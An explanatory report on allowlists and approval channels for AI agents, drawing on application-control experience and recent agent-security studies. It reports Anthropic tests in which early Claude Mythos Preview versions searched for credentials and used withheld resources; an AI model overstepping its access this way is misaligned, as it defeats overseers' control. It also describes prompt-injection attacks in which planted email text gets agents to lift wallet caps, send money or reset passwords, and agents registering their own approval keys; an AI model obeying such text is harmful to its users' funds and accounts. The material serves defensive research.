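Most of these experiments reveal little about poisoned lists, because they start from a list that no one has tampered with. Shi and colleagues assume the user's request is honest, and Aljumaily and colleagues put the rules where the attacker can't change them. So a firm whose list already contains an attacker's account can't expect attacks to succeed only 1% of the time.

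In one simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues removed rules at random from their strictest check and recorded the severity, from 0 to 10, of the worst action the attacker achieved. Average severity was 0.69 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and 5.32 when that chance was 60%. These averages probably understate the harm from deliberate poisoning, because an attacker who could choose which rule to remove would need to remove only the one that blocked the attack.

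Rules written by a model can be faulty from the start. Progent's rule writer reads the descriptions of the available tools before the task begins. Shi and colleagues treat those descriptions as trustworthy, but the descriptions may come from a third party's tool server. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tests attacks that use descriptions written to mislead the rule writers of Progent and a similar system, DRIFT. Across the defences it examined, agents under attack still completed most of their tasks, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would have little reason to suspect the allowlist.

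## What organisations' experience with allowlisting shows

Organisations have run allowlists on office computers for years, through software updates, staff turnover and complaints about blocked programs. Security staff call this application control, meaning that a computer runs only the programs on its list. This experience is a better guide to maintaining a list than the agent tests in the previous section, which were short, although office programs change far less from day to day than an agent's requests do.

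### What a rule records about a program

If the firm wants its computers to run a particular PDF converter, the administrator has to decide which property of the converter the allowlist should record. Sedgewick and colleagues compare the options in their NIST guide.

A path rule permits every program in a named folder. It needs little upkeep, because a patched version of a program is installed in the same folder and is allowed immediately. Used alone, the rule is very weak, since anything an attacker saves in that folder will also run. It is stronger if only administrators can write to the folder. Rules based on a file's name or size are also poor, because an attacker can give malware the same name and size as a common program.

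A publisher rule permits any software that a given supplier has signed. The administrator has to change it only when the firm takes on a new supplier or a supplier replaces its signing key. But the rule also permits the supplier's other products and old versions of the converter with known flaws.

A fingerprint rule permits one exact file, regardless of its name or location. Each patch changes the file, so the administrator has to add the new fingerprint before the patched program can run. They also have to remove the old fingerprint, or the flawed version can still run.

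Sedgewick and colleagues consider combining signatures and fingerprints generally the most accurate option, but burdensome. In their procedure, the administrator uses the signature to confirm that a patch is genuine, then adds the patch's fingerprint to the allowlist. The fingerprint therefore protects the file between updates, but during an update the firm relies on the signature alone.

The office agent could use fingerprint rules without much trouble, because its three commands change only when their suppliers release updates. A programmer's agent writes new programs all day, and publisher and fingerprint rules would both block them because they are unsigned and their fingerprints aren't on any list. A path rule for the project folder would instead permit every program the agent writes there.

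### Adoption in the Australian government

Australia publishes unusually detailed figures on application control. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is responsible for the government's cyber security, recommends it to public bodies as one of eight security measures called the Essential Eight. ASD grades each measure from level 0 to level 3. Since July 2022, government policy has required departments and similar bodies to reach level 2 on all eight, but only encourages government companies and some other bodies to do so. The newest results are in ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), which draws on a survey of 180 public bodies, 94% of those eligible.

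| Financial year | Application control at level 2 or higher | All eight measures at level 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57% | 25% |
| 2023–24 | 36% | 15% |
| 2024–25 | 48% | 22% |

ASD attributes the fall in 2023–24 to stricter requirements introduced in November 2023. To reach level 2, an agency now has to review its rules every year and block the programs on a list that Microsoft recommends. ASD had previously asked for this blocking only at level 3. If the same bodies answered in both years, more than a third of those that had met the old requirement didn't meet the new one. Many agencies therefore had a working allowlist but weren't reviewing it each year, or weren't blocking the programs that Microsoft considers dangerous.

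The survey figures could understate or overstate the use of application control. An agency below level 2 may still use a weaker form of it, so 48% understates how many have it at all. But agencies grade themselves, and ASD's specialists carried out only seven detailed assessments in 2024–25, so nearly every agency's result rests on its own answers. Agencies may also count a substitute measure if it gives equivalent protection.

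Old equipment explains some of the difficulty. In the same survey, 59% of agencies said that technology no longer supported by its makers had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, down from 71% a year earlier.

The next annual report is due by the end of 2026, but the series may soon become hard to continue. On 15 October 2026, ASD launched a successor to the Essential Eight called the Essentials, which has separate chapters for office systems, industrial equipment and cloud services. ASD will maintain both frameworks during a transition. According to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, organisations will report on their security area by area instead of moving up through maturity levels.

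About half of these agencies still fall short of level 2, even though they have central IT departments and many are obliged to comply. Individuals who run agents have no such department or obligation. Sedgewick and colleagues think application control is generally not feasible on home and small-office computers that aren't centrally managed, and they warn that even a large organisation needs dedicated staff to maintain it. They recommend it most strongly for computers that face high risks, and find it more practical where the work is consistent. The office agent does the same few things every week, so it is a good candidate by that standard, but a small firm may have nobody assigned to maintain its list.

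### Does application control prevent intrusions?

Sedgewick and colleagues expect an allowlist to stop malware that antivirus software misses. This is expert judgement based on how the technology works, not on a comparison of infection rates in organisations with and without allowlists.

ASD's judgement is better informed because it draws on intelligence about attackers, the incidents it responds to, tests in which specialists try to break into systems, and its work helping agencies to apply the Essential Eight. But its report to parliament doesn't compare intrusions at agencies with and without application control.

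The incident totals that ASD does publish don't show whether application control made a difference. ASD responded to 408 incidents reported by public bodies in 2024–25 and 406 the year before, while the share of agencies with level 2 application control rose by 12 percentage points. But the totals cover every kind of incident, including kinds that no list of programs could prevent, such as an outsider logging in with a stolen password. They also depend on what agencies notice and report. Only 35% of agencies said they reported at least half of the incidents they observed, and an agency that improves its monitoring will probably find more incidents.

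A useful comparison would need similar organisations with similar monitoring, some with application control and some without. An easier method would be to count how many of the programs a list had blocked were malware. That would show how often the list stopped malware, but not how often another defence would have stopped it anyway.

Agents are in some ways easier to study, because researchers can run the same attacks with and without a defence, but those attacks are artificial. A firm deciding how much to rely on its agent's allowlist has good measurements of artificial attacks on agents and informed opinion about real attacks on office computers. It can't work out from either how many real attacks on its agent the list would stop.

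### Learning periods

An organisation that uses thousands of programs needs a way to generate its first list, and Sedgewick and colleagues describe two. The organisation can obtain details of known good programs from its supplier and add its own in-house software, or it can scan a computer and approve everything it finds there.

Most products also have an audit mode, which lets every program run and records those the list would have blocked. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend testing in this mode before blocking anything. The administrator can see from the records which legitimate programs are missing from the list and how the product reacts to software updates. A product may be unsuitable if, for example, administrators can install security fixes only by turning it off.

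If an organisation approves everything in the scan or the records, any malware already on the computer goes onto the list, and the check permits it from then on. Sedgewick and colleagues therefore say the scan should be run on a clean computer, with a freshly installed and fully patched system that no ordinary user has used.

During the weeks when an organisation is building its allowlist from existing use, it effectively has a denylist, and any mistake made then remains in the finished list.

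The length of the learning period involves a trade-off. Let *f* be the chance that staff need a certain legitimate program on any given day, *h* the chance that something harmful runs on any given day, and *T* the length of the period in days. If the days are independent, then:

- the chance of missing the legitimate program is (1 − *f*)ᵀ
- the chance of recording something harmful is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

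If staff need a program on average one day in thirty, a 30-day learning period has a 36% chance of missing it, and a 90-day period has a 5% chance. But if harmful software runs on one day in a thousand (an illustrative figure), the longer period raises the chance of recording it from 3% to about 9%. Learning from a clean computer avoids recording harmful software but misses more of the programs staff need, because nobody has worked on it yet.

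The idea of a clean computer doesn't transfer well to agents. A newly installed office agent has no malware on it, but the first email it opens may hijack it, and a learning period would then record the attacker's website as a normal destination. To get a clean record, the firm would have to let the agent practise on messages its own staff had written or checked. Audit mode is also riskier for an agent than for an office computer that had no application control before. The computer is no less protected than before while the firm observes it, but an agent in audit mode could make real payments to strangers. The firm would need to simulate the payments, or have a person approve each one, until the list was ready.

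It is safer to write the rule first and then observe what it would block. Santa, a program that enforces allowlists on Macs, now offers this for network connections. In *Announcing Santa & Workshop 2026.6*, North Pole Security, which maintains Santa, suggests auditing a rule first and switching it to block once blocking seems unlikely to disrupt users. It gives the example of a programming tool that may contact only the firm's internal package registry. Malware that contacts another site during the audit is then recorded as a violation. The administrator could still let the malware through by adding an exception for every recorded violation.

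The same records could help administrators review old entries. Santa logs each connection's destination, the rule that matched and the decision, so an administrator could find network rules that nothing has matched for a year and ask whether anyone still needs them. A rarely used rule may still be necessary, though. The office agent might contact the tax office only a few times a year, and removing that entry would block the connection when the agent next needed it.

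### Trusted installers and reputation services

Software keeps changing after the learning period. If a firm installs patches quickly, its allowlist may block the patched programs as unknown. To avoid this, many products let the administrator name trusted updaters. Any file that a trusted updater adds or modifies joins the list automatically. According to Sedgewick and colleagues, administrators can give similar status to publishers, particular users such as system administrators, and network locations.

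This changes what the administrator has to judge. Let *L* be the current list, and let *N* be the set of new or changed files that the trusted updaters write. The list after an update is

*L* ∪ *N*.

The administrator makes a single decision to trust the updater, and nobody examines the members of *N* individually. An attacker who controls the updater, or gets it to install the wrong thing, can therefore add entries without editing the list.

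Google extended the principle for its programmers, who constantly created programs that no list could contain. Suh and Saltonstall (2021) explain in *Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* that an administrator can "bless" a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program. Every program the compiler produces may then run, but only on the computer that compiled it.

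This is a sensible compromise for a human programmer, because malware that arrives as a finished program is still blocked. But it removes most of the protection when the programmer is a coding agent, because a hijacked agent can write the attacker's program, compile it and run it, all with permitted steps. The entry has much the same effect as allowing an interpreter such as Python. Restricting it to one computer still helps, since the harm can't spread to other machines through the list.

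Reputation services also reduce the work by reporting whether a publisher or other source is generally associated with harmful or harmless software. The product can use this to decide about a new file without waiting for a person. The weakness is with unknown publishers, which have no bad reputation, so a product that permits everything without a bad reputation is in effect using a denylist. An organisation can avoid this by permitting only publishers with an established good reputation, but it will then block a good deal of harmless new software. It also has to consider how easily someone could fake the reputation, as people do with stars on GitHub.

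### Employees who vote

Google had the same problem with programs that employees wanted to install. Its workforce was too large for a central team to review every request, so Google let employees approve programs by voting in a system called Upvote.

Suh and Saltonstall describe how this works on a Mac. When an employee tries to run an unknown program, Santa blocks it. The employee can then vote to allow it, after seeing an analysis from VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Two thresholds determine what the votes do:

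1. When a program reaches the lower threshold, the people who voted for it can run it. Anyone else who wants it must still vote.
2. When it reaches the much higher threshold, everyone in the company can run it.

The organisation chooses both numbers. If an employee flags a program as malware, voting stops until an administrator reviews it. Upvote weights each vote by who cast it.

Administrators can still approve a publisher's certificate, after which nobody has to vote on that publisher's programs. Employees can also vote on an application instead of on each program file inside it. Software developers can ask to leave the strict mode. If their computer passes certain checks, it switches to a mode that blocks only programs known to be bad. Suh and Saltonstall advise limiting this to exceptional cases, because those computers no longer have an allowlist.

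The design has two strengths. A mistake stays on the voters' own computers until the program reaches the higher threshold. A single sceptic can also stop the vote, and that is worth more than it may seem. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% refused a dangerous command. If ten such people considered a harmful program independently, the chance that at least one refused would be

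1 − 0.864¹⁰ ≈ 77%.

With three people it would be about 36%. The comparison is loose, since refusing a command differs from reporting malware, and voters are seldom independent. A colleague's recommendation may persuade all ten, and the people who vote tend to be those who want the program.

Suh and Saltonstall acknowledge that the approach carries some risk but judge that its benefits outweigh it. They give no figures on how often employees approved malware, how many computers had exemptions or how many infections the system prevented. When the Upvote team stopped updating the public version of its code, it wrote briefly in Upvote's *Note* that "social allowlisting works at Google" and that the internal version had moved to newer technology that would take too much effort to adapt for outsiders.

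Google's experience shows that a very large company can tolerate application control for a long time. Google created Santa, an application control tool, in 2014. Some of Santa's original creators later founded North Pole Security, which started its own version of the tool in 2024, and Google began directing users to that version in 2025. North Pole Security says that Santa has protected Google's computers for more than a decade. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but an employer would be unlikely to keep a tool that long if it regularly stopped people from working.

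If a firm let its agents vote on requests, it would lose the main benefit of voting, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. An injected message that fools one of them would probably fool most of the others, so ten votes would be little better than one. The votes have to come from people who have each looked at the request separately.

### Attacks that use approved programs

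An attacker who can't bring in a new program can use the ones already there, which security specialists call living off the land. An operating system comes with hundreds of tools for administrators, and some of them can download files, change settings or start other code. The system's publisher has signed them all, so a rule that permits everything from that publisher permits these tools too.

ASD gives the growth of this technique as a reason for its stricter requirements of November 2023. The list that agencies now have to apply at level 2 is a denylist that takes dangerous tools back out of the allowlist. If *L* is the set of programs that the allowlist permits and *D* the set on Microsoft's list, what may run is

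*L* \ *D*,

meaning everything in *L* that isn't also in *D*. The combination is stricter than the allowlist alone, but *D* can still miss dangerous tools, like any denylist. An allowlist that names individual programs depends less on *D*, because an administrator who never approved a dangerous tool doesn't need to remove it.

Scripts are a larger gap. A script is a text file of commands that an interpreter carries out, so the program that runs is the interpreter, which is usually on the allowlist. Sedgewick and colleagues note that some products can permit or block individual scripts, while others can only control a whole scripting language, generally by blocking its interpreter. Santa ignores scripts altogether. North Pole Security's *Known limitations* explains that Santa's developers decided the benefit of managing scripts didn't justify the administrative work. Several ordinary applications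 also create temporary scripts, and blocking those could cause problems. Santa also doesn't check the libraries, or shared pieces of code, that an approved program loads after it has started.

That decision made sense for employees' laptops, where an attacker first had to get a script onto the machine and have someone run it, but it makes application control a poor fit for agents that write code. NVIDIA points out that agents increasingly write short scripts to do a job and then discard them. A product like Santa treats a hundred different scripts run through Python as one approved program run a hundred times. NVIDIA recommends enforcing limits through the operating system instead, as a sandbox does.

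Application control can still prevent a hijacked agent from running a ready-made malicious program it has downloaded. But it can't replace the sandbox, and a firm that already has it on every laptop shouldn't assume that its coding agents are covered.

### Malware with a valid signature

Publisher rules rest on the assumption that an attacker can't sign malware as somebody else. In *Certified Malware*, a 2017 University of Maryland study, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras measured how often this assumption fails on Windows. They found 325 signed malware samples, of which 189 (58.2%) had valid signatures and 136 had malformed ones, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*.

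A publisher rule that verifies signatures properly would reject the malformed ones but accept any of the 189 samples whose apparent publisher was on the list. The study doesn't show how many of those would have run on a typical office computer, because that depends on which publishers the owner trusts. The 58.2% figure is the share with valid signatures among malware samples that had some kind of signature, not among all malware. The result does show that valid signatures on malware were not limited to a few famous attacks.

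Some well-known cases of signed malware were serious, though. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, was signed. In another case, attackers distributed a signed but tampered version of CCleaner, a popular program for tidying up computers. The CCleaner case is a particular problem for the procedure that combines signatures with fingerprints, because an administrator who checked the tampered release would have found a valid signature and added the release's fingerprint to the allowlist.

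The usual remedy is revocation. The company that issued a signing certificate declares it invalid, and computers are supposed to stop trusting it. *The Broken Shield*, by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, examines why revocation fails. It cites the team's earlier finding that about two thirds of the compromised certificates had not been revoked. It reports delays in discovering compromised certificates and further delays in revoking them. News of a revocation also sometimes failed to reach users' computers, which went on trusting the certificate.

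Revoking a certificate may not block malware signed with it, even if the revocation reaches the computer checking the signature. The issuer can make the revocation take effect from a chosen date, so that programs the honest publisher signed earlier keep running. If that date is too late, malware signed before it also remains valid. Kim and colleagues found signed malware that had remained valid after revocation because of such errors.

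Any scheme for signing agents' tool definitions would also need a quick way to withdraw trust, and the firm's software would have to check for withdrawals every time it used a tool, not only on installation. When the firm discovers that a publisher's key was stolen, it also has to review what that publisher signed between the theft and the discovery. Windows had an established revocation system with professional issuers, yet most compromised certificates stayed in use. Tool servers are less prepared than Windows was, since most lack signatures of any kind.

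### Lists of script sources on websites

Websites have tried allowlists too. Most web pages load scripts, and in an attack called cross-site scripting, an attacker exploits a bug in the site to insert a script into a page. The visitor's browser runs it as though the site's owner had written it. A standard called Content Security Policy (CSP) lets the owner send the browser a list of domains from which scripts may come. The browser then refuses scripts from anywhere else, even if the site has a bug.

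In *CSP is Dead, Long Live CSP* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google tested how well these lists worked in practice. They searched about 100 billion pages from more than a billion hostnames and found policies on 1,680,867 hosts, or less than 0.2% of the hostnames. An attacker who had found a cross-site scripting bug could bypass 94.72% of the distinct policies.

The allowlists caused most of these failures. *We Broke all CSPs and You Won’t Believe What Happened Next!*, the researchers' HITB talk the following year, reports that attackers could bypass 75.81% of policies because of the allowlist. About 19% more could be bypassed because of other faults. A site owner usually lists a domain for one file, but the domain can host thousands. If an attacker can use any of the other files to run their own code, the browser will load that file because it comes from a permitted source.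 Agents' lists of websites have the same fault when they permit a whole domain for a single function.

These figures are ten years old and count distinct policies, not websites or visitors, so they are weak evidence of how many sites are vulnerable today. They are still a rare measurement of allowlists that administrators wrote and deployed. Most of those administrators presumably believed their lists worked, and they wouldn't have noticed a problem in ordinary use, because a list that permits too much never breaks a page.

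Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended that owners mark individual scripts as trusted instead of trusting whole domains. Each time the server sends a page, it generates a fresh random value, called a nonce, and attaches it to the policy and to every script that belongs there. The browser runs only scripts with the right nonce, which an attacker who injects a script can't guess because it changes with each page. If a script never changes, the owner can use its fingerprint instead. The researchers also proposed a setting called "strict-dynamic", which lets a marked script load the further scripts it needs without the owner listing their sources. They had already used such a policy on a complex application and said it made CSP much easier to deploy.

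The equivalent for an agent would be a mark on each legitimate request. Anthropic's fix for Claude Cowork comes close, since its proxy passes only requests that carry the current session's token. But nonces work on websites because the server adds them only to the scripts it put on the page, and the attacker's script arrives separately. An agent's model writes both the requests the user wants and those an attacker has asked for, so if the model attached the mark, both would carry it. Separate software has to decide which requests to mark, and it can do so only if it has a record of what the user asked for from a source the attacker can't write to.

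## Who may safely edit the list

Whoever can edit an allowlist holds every permission it could grant. A hijacked agent that cannot edit the list can make only requests that match its current entries. If the attacker can also get entries added, the agent can make requests that match any entry the system would accept. For the office agent's payment tool, that means payments to almost any bank account in the world.

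To judge a possible editor, the firm therefore has to work out what an attacker would need to control to add an entry in that editor's name. An editor can usually add entries in several ways. A manager may be able to add payees from the office computer, from a phone, or by resetting a forgotten password through an emailed or texted link. The attacker needs only the easiest of these, so anyone who can complete the manager's password reset can edit the list too.

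Suppose a new cardboard-box supplier emails the firm its first bill. The payment provider refuses the payment because the supplier's account isn't one of the eleven on the list. Kodathala saw the same problem when testing aiAuthZ with a list of known payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The gateway blocked all seven harmful calls that two models made under attack, but it also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%.

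Somebody has to be able to add a legitimate supplier, such as a box maker, to the allowlist. But an attacker's bill arrives in the same inbox and looks much like the supplier's, with a name, an amount and an account number.

### The agent or a second model

If the agent can add payees to the list, it can pay the box maker within seconds. But an attacker only has to hijack the agent to get paid just as quickly, and one email may be enough to do that. Coding agents that could rewrite their own settings had the same flaw.

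A second model could review each addition, but its judgment depends heavily on what it sees. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers, each judging 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's own description of what it wanted to do, and 98% when they read a card that trusted software had generated from the actual request. In one example, the agent truthfully described an email addressed to the user's boss but left out a second, hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they read the description and refused it when they read the card.

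The card also made the models refuse 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

These results are good, but the models had an easier job than reviewing new payees, because they compared a request with a task that the user had spelled out. "Pay whatever is due" doesn't mention the box maker or anyone else, so an accurate card with the attacker's account number on it fits the task just as well. A second model that reads only the bill and the request also can't find out who owns the account. Progent, which had a model write rules for each task, required outside approval for any change that widened them, and the same limit makes sense here. If the second model can refuse additions but not make them, its mistakes delay payments without sending money to strangers.

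### Codes sent to the user's mailbox

If only the user can add entries, an attacker has to impersonate the user, which is sometimes easy. Kodathala and colleagues describe two cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers attacked live agents. In one, an outsider changed their display name to the owner's, and the agent gave them administrative access. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted a message but tried to verify it by asking the account that might have been compromised.

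Many services send a one-time code by email instead. Circle does this for its agent wallets, where the owner can set spending caps and a list of recipients. The owner logs in with an emailed code, and Circle emails a second code to confirm any new spending policy. Both codes go to the same inbox, so a program that can read that inbox can get both.

In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that program is the agent. They gave ten models, all released between April and July 2026, a Circle wallet with a $10 spending cap and access to the user's email, and asked each only to summarise new messages. The mail contained planted text meant to get the model to lift the cap. Seven of the ten models lifted it in at least one of 50 runs.

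PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) gives the figure as nine of ten, based on a post by the team's research institute, but the team's paper reports seven. The Claude models never lifted the cap, while models from Qwen and DeepSeek were the easiest to fool. The researchers used the same attack on all ten models, so an attacker who tailored it to one model would probably do better.

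These repeated trials ended once the cap was gone. In one complete run with a DeepSeek model, the agent went on to send $1,000 to an address the researchers had chosen. A similar attack on a shopping site, where the agent had no password, got five of the ten models to reset the user's password through the mailbox.

Circle's computers enforced the cap correctly throughout. Even if the firm keeps a list on someone else's machine, an agent that has the code can still edit it, because the service accepts changes from anyone with the code.

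The researchers reported their results to Circle on 22 September 2026. They say Circle acknowledged the report and added a warning to its documentation. In the warning, Circle tells users to enter the code themselves and never to give an agent unrestricted access to the email account. In another version of the same guide, Circle says more mildly that an agent with access to the inbox "can authenticate on your behalf".

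The warning is sound, but the office agent's whole job is to read the mail. The firm could have the codes sent to a separate mailbox, which costs almost nothing and would stop the simplest form of the attack. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that an agent might still reach a forbidden inbox through a saved password or a browser left logged in.

### What an approval channel needs

Breckenridge and colleagues also work out which approval procedures could be secure even if the agent has taken over the user's computer. They assume the agent controls everything the computer displays and sends, and that the service receiving the approvals is honest. A procedure is secure if the service accepts a change only when a person has seen and approved that same change.

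They prove that no procedure is secure if all communication between the person and the service passes through the computer. The agent can run its own copy of the person's part in the procedure and have the copy answer "yes". The service then receives exactly the messages it would have received from a person who approved, so it can't tell the difference. A password doesn't solve this, because the agent can read it as soon as the manager types it.

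The manager therefore needs some trusted channel outside the agent's reach, such as a phone, a hardware device or a visit to a bank branch. That is necessary but not sufficient. Consider four properties of the device:

- *a*: the agent cannot read what the device shows the manager
- *b*: the agent cannot forge what the manager tells the device
- *c*: the agent cannot read what the service sends the device
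- *d*: the agent cannot forge what the device sends the service

A secure procedure exists if and only if

(*a* or *b*) and (*c* or *d*).

With *a*, the device can show a secret code beside the request, and only someone who has seen the screen can enter the code. With *b*, the manager can press a physical button that software can't press. The conditions on *c* and *d* matter most when the manager first registers the device. The service has to be sure that the key it registers is inside the manager's device and that the agent didn't make it up. Some manufacturers build in a certificate that proves this, which is known as attestation.

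Many common devices fail one half of the test, by the researchers' assessment.

| Device | Link with the person | Link with the service | Secure if the agent controls the computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text message | Fails | Fails | No |
| Security key with a button but no screen | Fails, because the computer can show one request and send another | Holds | No |
| Typical phone app that asks the user to approve | Holds | Fails, because the service can't verify where the key is | No |
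| Bank's handheld card reader, on which the user types the payment details | Holds | Holds if the user doesn't let the agent use the reader | Yes, with an honest user |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Holds | Holds | Yes |

The distinction in the card reader's row matters because users may help the agent get past the check. Someone tired of approving requests could leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the agent the PIN. The researchers built a phone app called Countersign that resists this by keeping the key in the phone's secure hardware and requiring a fingerprint or face scan for each approval. The iPhone version gives this protection only if nobody has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, and the service can do little to check that.

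The list of registered devices is itself an allowlist, and whoever can edit it can approve any payee. Kodathala and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent registers its own key for a user who has none and then approves its own requests. Their remedy is to send the user a one-time registration link by another route. A lost phone creates the same danger, because Countersign has no backup key and the phone's owner must register again. The firm has to protect that step as carefully as the list of payees. If it sends out a new registration link on request, the device no longer provides the protection it was meant to.

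### Approving the exact change

A trusted device can prove that the manager approved something, but the system must also show the manager the change accurately and apply exactly that change. Otherwise the manager could approve the box maker while the agent adds somebody else.

Kodathala and colleagues checked whether an action could be changed after a person approved it in ten frameworks for building agents. They wrote small test programs for nine and inspected the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Some frameworks had more than one approval mechanism and others had none, which left eight mechanisms they could assess. Three executed only what the person had approved. In four, something other than the person could change the action after approval. The last prevented changes through its normal interface, but a program that could write to its stored data could still change the action.

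None of the seven mechanisms that could be tested for flooding limited how many approval requests an agent could raise in one run. In five frameworks, a single model step produced 20 pending approvals. The tests didn't cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. Developers can close several of these gaps with careful work on top of the framework, so the results describe the frameworks' default behavior.

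Their own system, ASU, handles a request in four steps:

1. The agent sends its request to a gateway on another machine, which puts it into a standard form and stores it.
2. The gateway generates a card from the stored request and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
3. If the user approves, the phone signs a fingerprint of the stored request.
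4. The gateway carries out the stored request. If the agent has meanwhile sent different details, the gateway refuses.

The researchers attacked several designs using simulated approvers, so the results don't measure how often real people would notice an attack. Changing or replaying a request after approval always worked against a design where the approval didn't name the action, and never worked against ASU. When the agent lied about what it was doing, 54% of attacks got past an approver who saw only its description, compared with 3% for ASU. But ASU didn't help an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the success rate of those attacks to 5%.

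In one version of the test, the user could approve "similar" payments in advance, which creates something like a temporary allowlist entry. With a simulated approver who made occasional mistakes, this reduced the success rate of attempts to redirect money to a new recipient from 20% to zero, because the software compared the recipients instead of the approver. With a careless approver, it raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later payments. A list of payees likewise makes checking reliable once an entry exists, but makes a mistake in adding the entry more harmful.

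The box maker's card should therefore show the supplier's name and full account number, and state that approval will also permit every later payment to that account. Asking only "Approve this payment?" would leave out the later payments.

### Is a second device worth having?

Kodathala and colleagues also tested whether the phone itself added protection and found no measurable difference. They compared ASU with a version in which trusted software showed the same card on the agent's own computer. The results were identical on AgentDojo and in 137 of 140 groups of scripted attacks. The other three groups differed because only ASU let users approve similar requests in advance.

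This is compatible with the proof that a trusted device is necessary, because the two results rest on different assumptions. The proof covers an agent that has taken over the whole computer and can alter what the screen shows. In the ASU experiments, the researchers took over the agent but left the computer's display intact. The confirmation on the computer was therefore already a trusted channel that the agent couldn't alter, and adding a phone brought no further benefit. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend a separate device where the computer may be compromised, or where someone will later need proof of who approved an action.

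The attacks on Circle's wallet didn't require control of the computer either, only access to the mailbox. A trusted on-screen confirmation would probably have stopped them, as long as the agent had no tool for clicking it.

The kind of confirmation a firm needs depends on what its agent can reach. An office agent with three restricted commands in a sandbox can't easily draw a false window on the manager's screen, so confirming changes on the manager's computer may be enough. An agent that operates the mouse and keyboard can press whatever button appears, and a coding agent with free use of the shell might find another way to confirm the change. For these two kinds of agent, the firm should use a phone or hardware device. If the payment provider already offers a suitable one, the firm might as well use it for the office agent too, since it will be needed only when the list changes.

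Neither approach ensures that approvers pay attention. Breckenridge and colleagues don't model whether people read what they approve. In the ASU tests, an agent that sent repeated requests succeeded every time when there was no limit on the number of requests, and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when there was one. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated approvers who grow careless over a session. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. This ranking depends on how quickly the researchers assumed people would tire. Still, if a firm adds one supplier a month and pays 130 bills a year, approving the payments takes far more attention than approving the list entries.

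### Administrators and rules on another machine

An organisation can allow only an administrator to change the list. Hijacking the agent is then not enough to alter it, because the attacker needs access to the administrator's account or has to deceive the administrator.

An agent may be able to use an administrator's rights if the administrator's password or key is stored on the agent's machine, or if the administrator runs an agent from the administrative account. Breckenridge and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests, in which early versions of Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's process data for login credentials and used resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

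aiAuthZ keeps its rules, its users' keys and its log on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. Each user signs every message with a personal key, and the gateway decides what a tool call may do from the role of the last person who sent a signed message. An email that claims to come from the owner therefore carries no authority. Only administrators can set the rules. The gateway can also hold the passwords for outside services and insert them into a request once it has approved it. An agent that finds a way around the gateway then has no password to use.

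Kodathala lists what would still defeat this design. An attacker who takes over the gateway's machine controls everything. Someone with enough access could also rewrite the whole log, and nobody could prove it unless the firm had stored a recent fingerprint of the log elsewhere. A prompt injection that arrives while the agent is working for the manager can exploit the manager's full permissions, within the limits set by the payee list. The firm therefore shouldn't let the manager add payees through the agent, even if the manager securely signs the instruction to read the mail.

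Settings that an organisation manages for its coding agents offer a weaker form of the same separation. Administrators write the rules centrally, but the agent's own program usually reads and enforces them on the user's machine. The program must make sure that only administrators can write to the location it reads them from, and Claude Code and several other agents failed to do this on Windows.

The administrator also needs to know whether the central list replaces the other lists or joins them. If users and projects can still add entries, the permitted set is

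*L*(admin) ∪ *L*(user) ∪ *L*(project),

and the administrator controls only the first part. In Claude Code, an organisation can set an option that ignores permission rules from any source but the managed settings. Without such an option, a central list sets a minimum of what the agent may do and no maximum, unless the administrator adds rules that forbid things.

Companies that move money can keep the rules on their own servers, where a hijacked agent can't alter them as it might alter a file on the user's laptop. In June 2026, Coinbase promised that customers would soon be able to limit the size of an agent's trades and what it may interact with. *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading* (Bulusu, 2026) reported in November that customers could now set trading limits and choose which products their agents may use. But the Circle tests show that a firm choosing such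 a service should find out what proof the service requires before it changes a limit, and whether the agent could supply that proof.

### Two people

Under a two-person rule, one person proposes an entry and another must approve it. An attacker who steals one account can propose a payee but can't add it. The rule also stops a dishonest employee from acting alone, which an authentication device can't do.

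Requiring two reviewers is less effective against inattention. At the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, two independent reviewers would stop a harmful request only about 25% of the time. Real reviewers may do worse, because each can assume that the other has checked. The firm can improve on this by giving them different jobs. If the manager confirms that the firm ordered boxes and the bookkeeper finds out who owns the account, the bookkeeper adds evidence that the manager didn't have.

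The two approvals also have to come through separate channels. If both people approve by replying to an email in a mailbox the agent can read and write to, an attacker who controls the agent can forge both replies. A small firm may not have a second suitable person, or that person may be on holiday when an approval is needed. Staff will then be tempted to share a password, which lets one person give both approvals even though the settings still require two.

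### What banks and exchanges do

This problem arose in banking long before it arose with AI agents. European standards for electronic payments require "strong customer authentication", which combines at least two independent proofs from what a customer knows, has or is. For a remote payment, the authentication code must also be tied to the amount and the payee, so it stops working if either changes. Kodathala and colleagues used this as the model for approvals that name the exact action.

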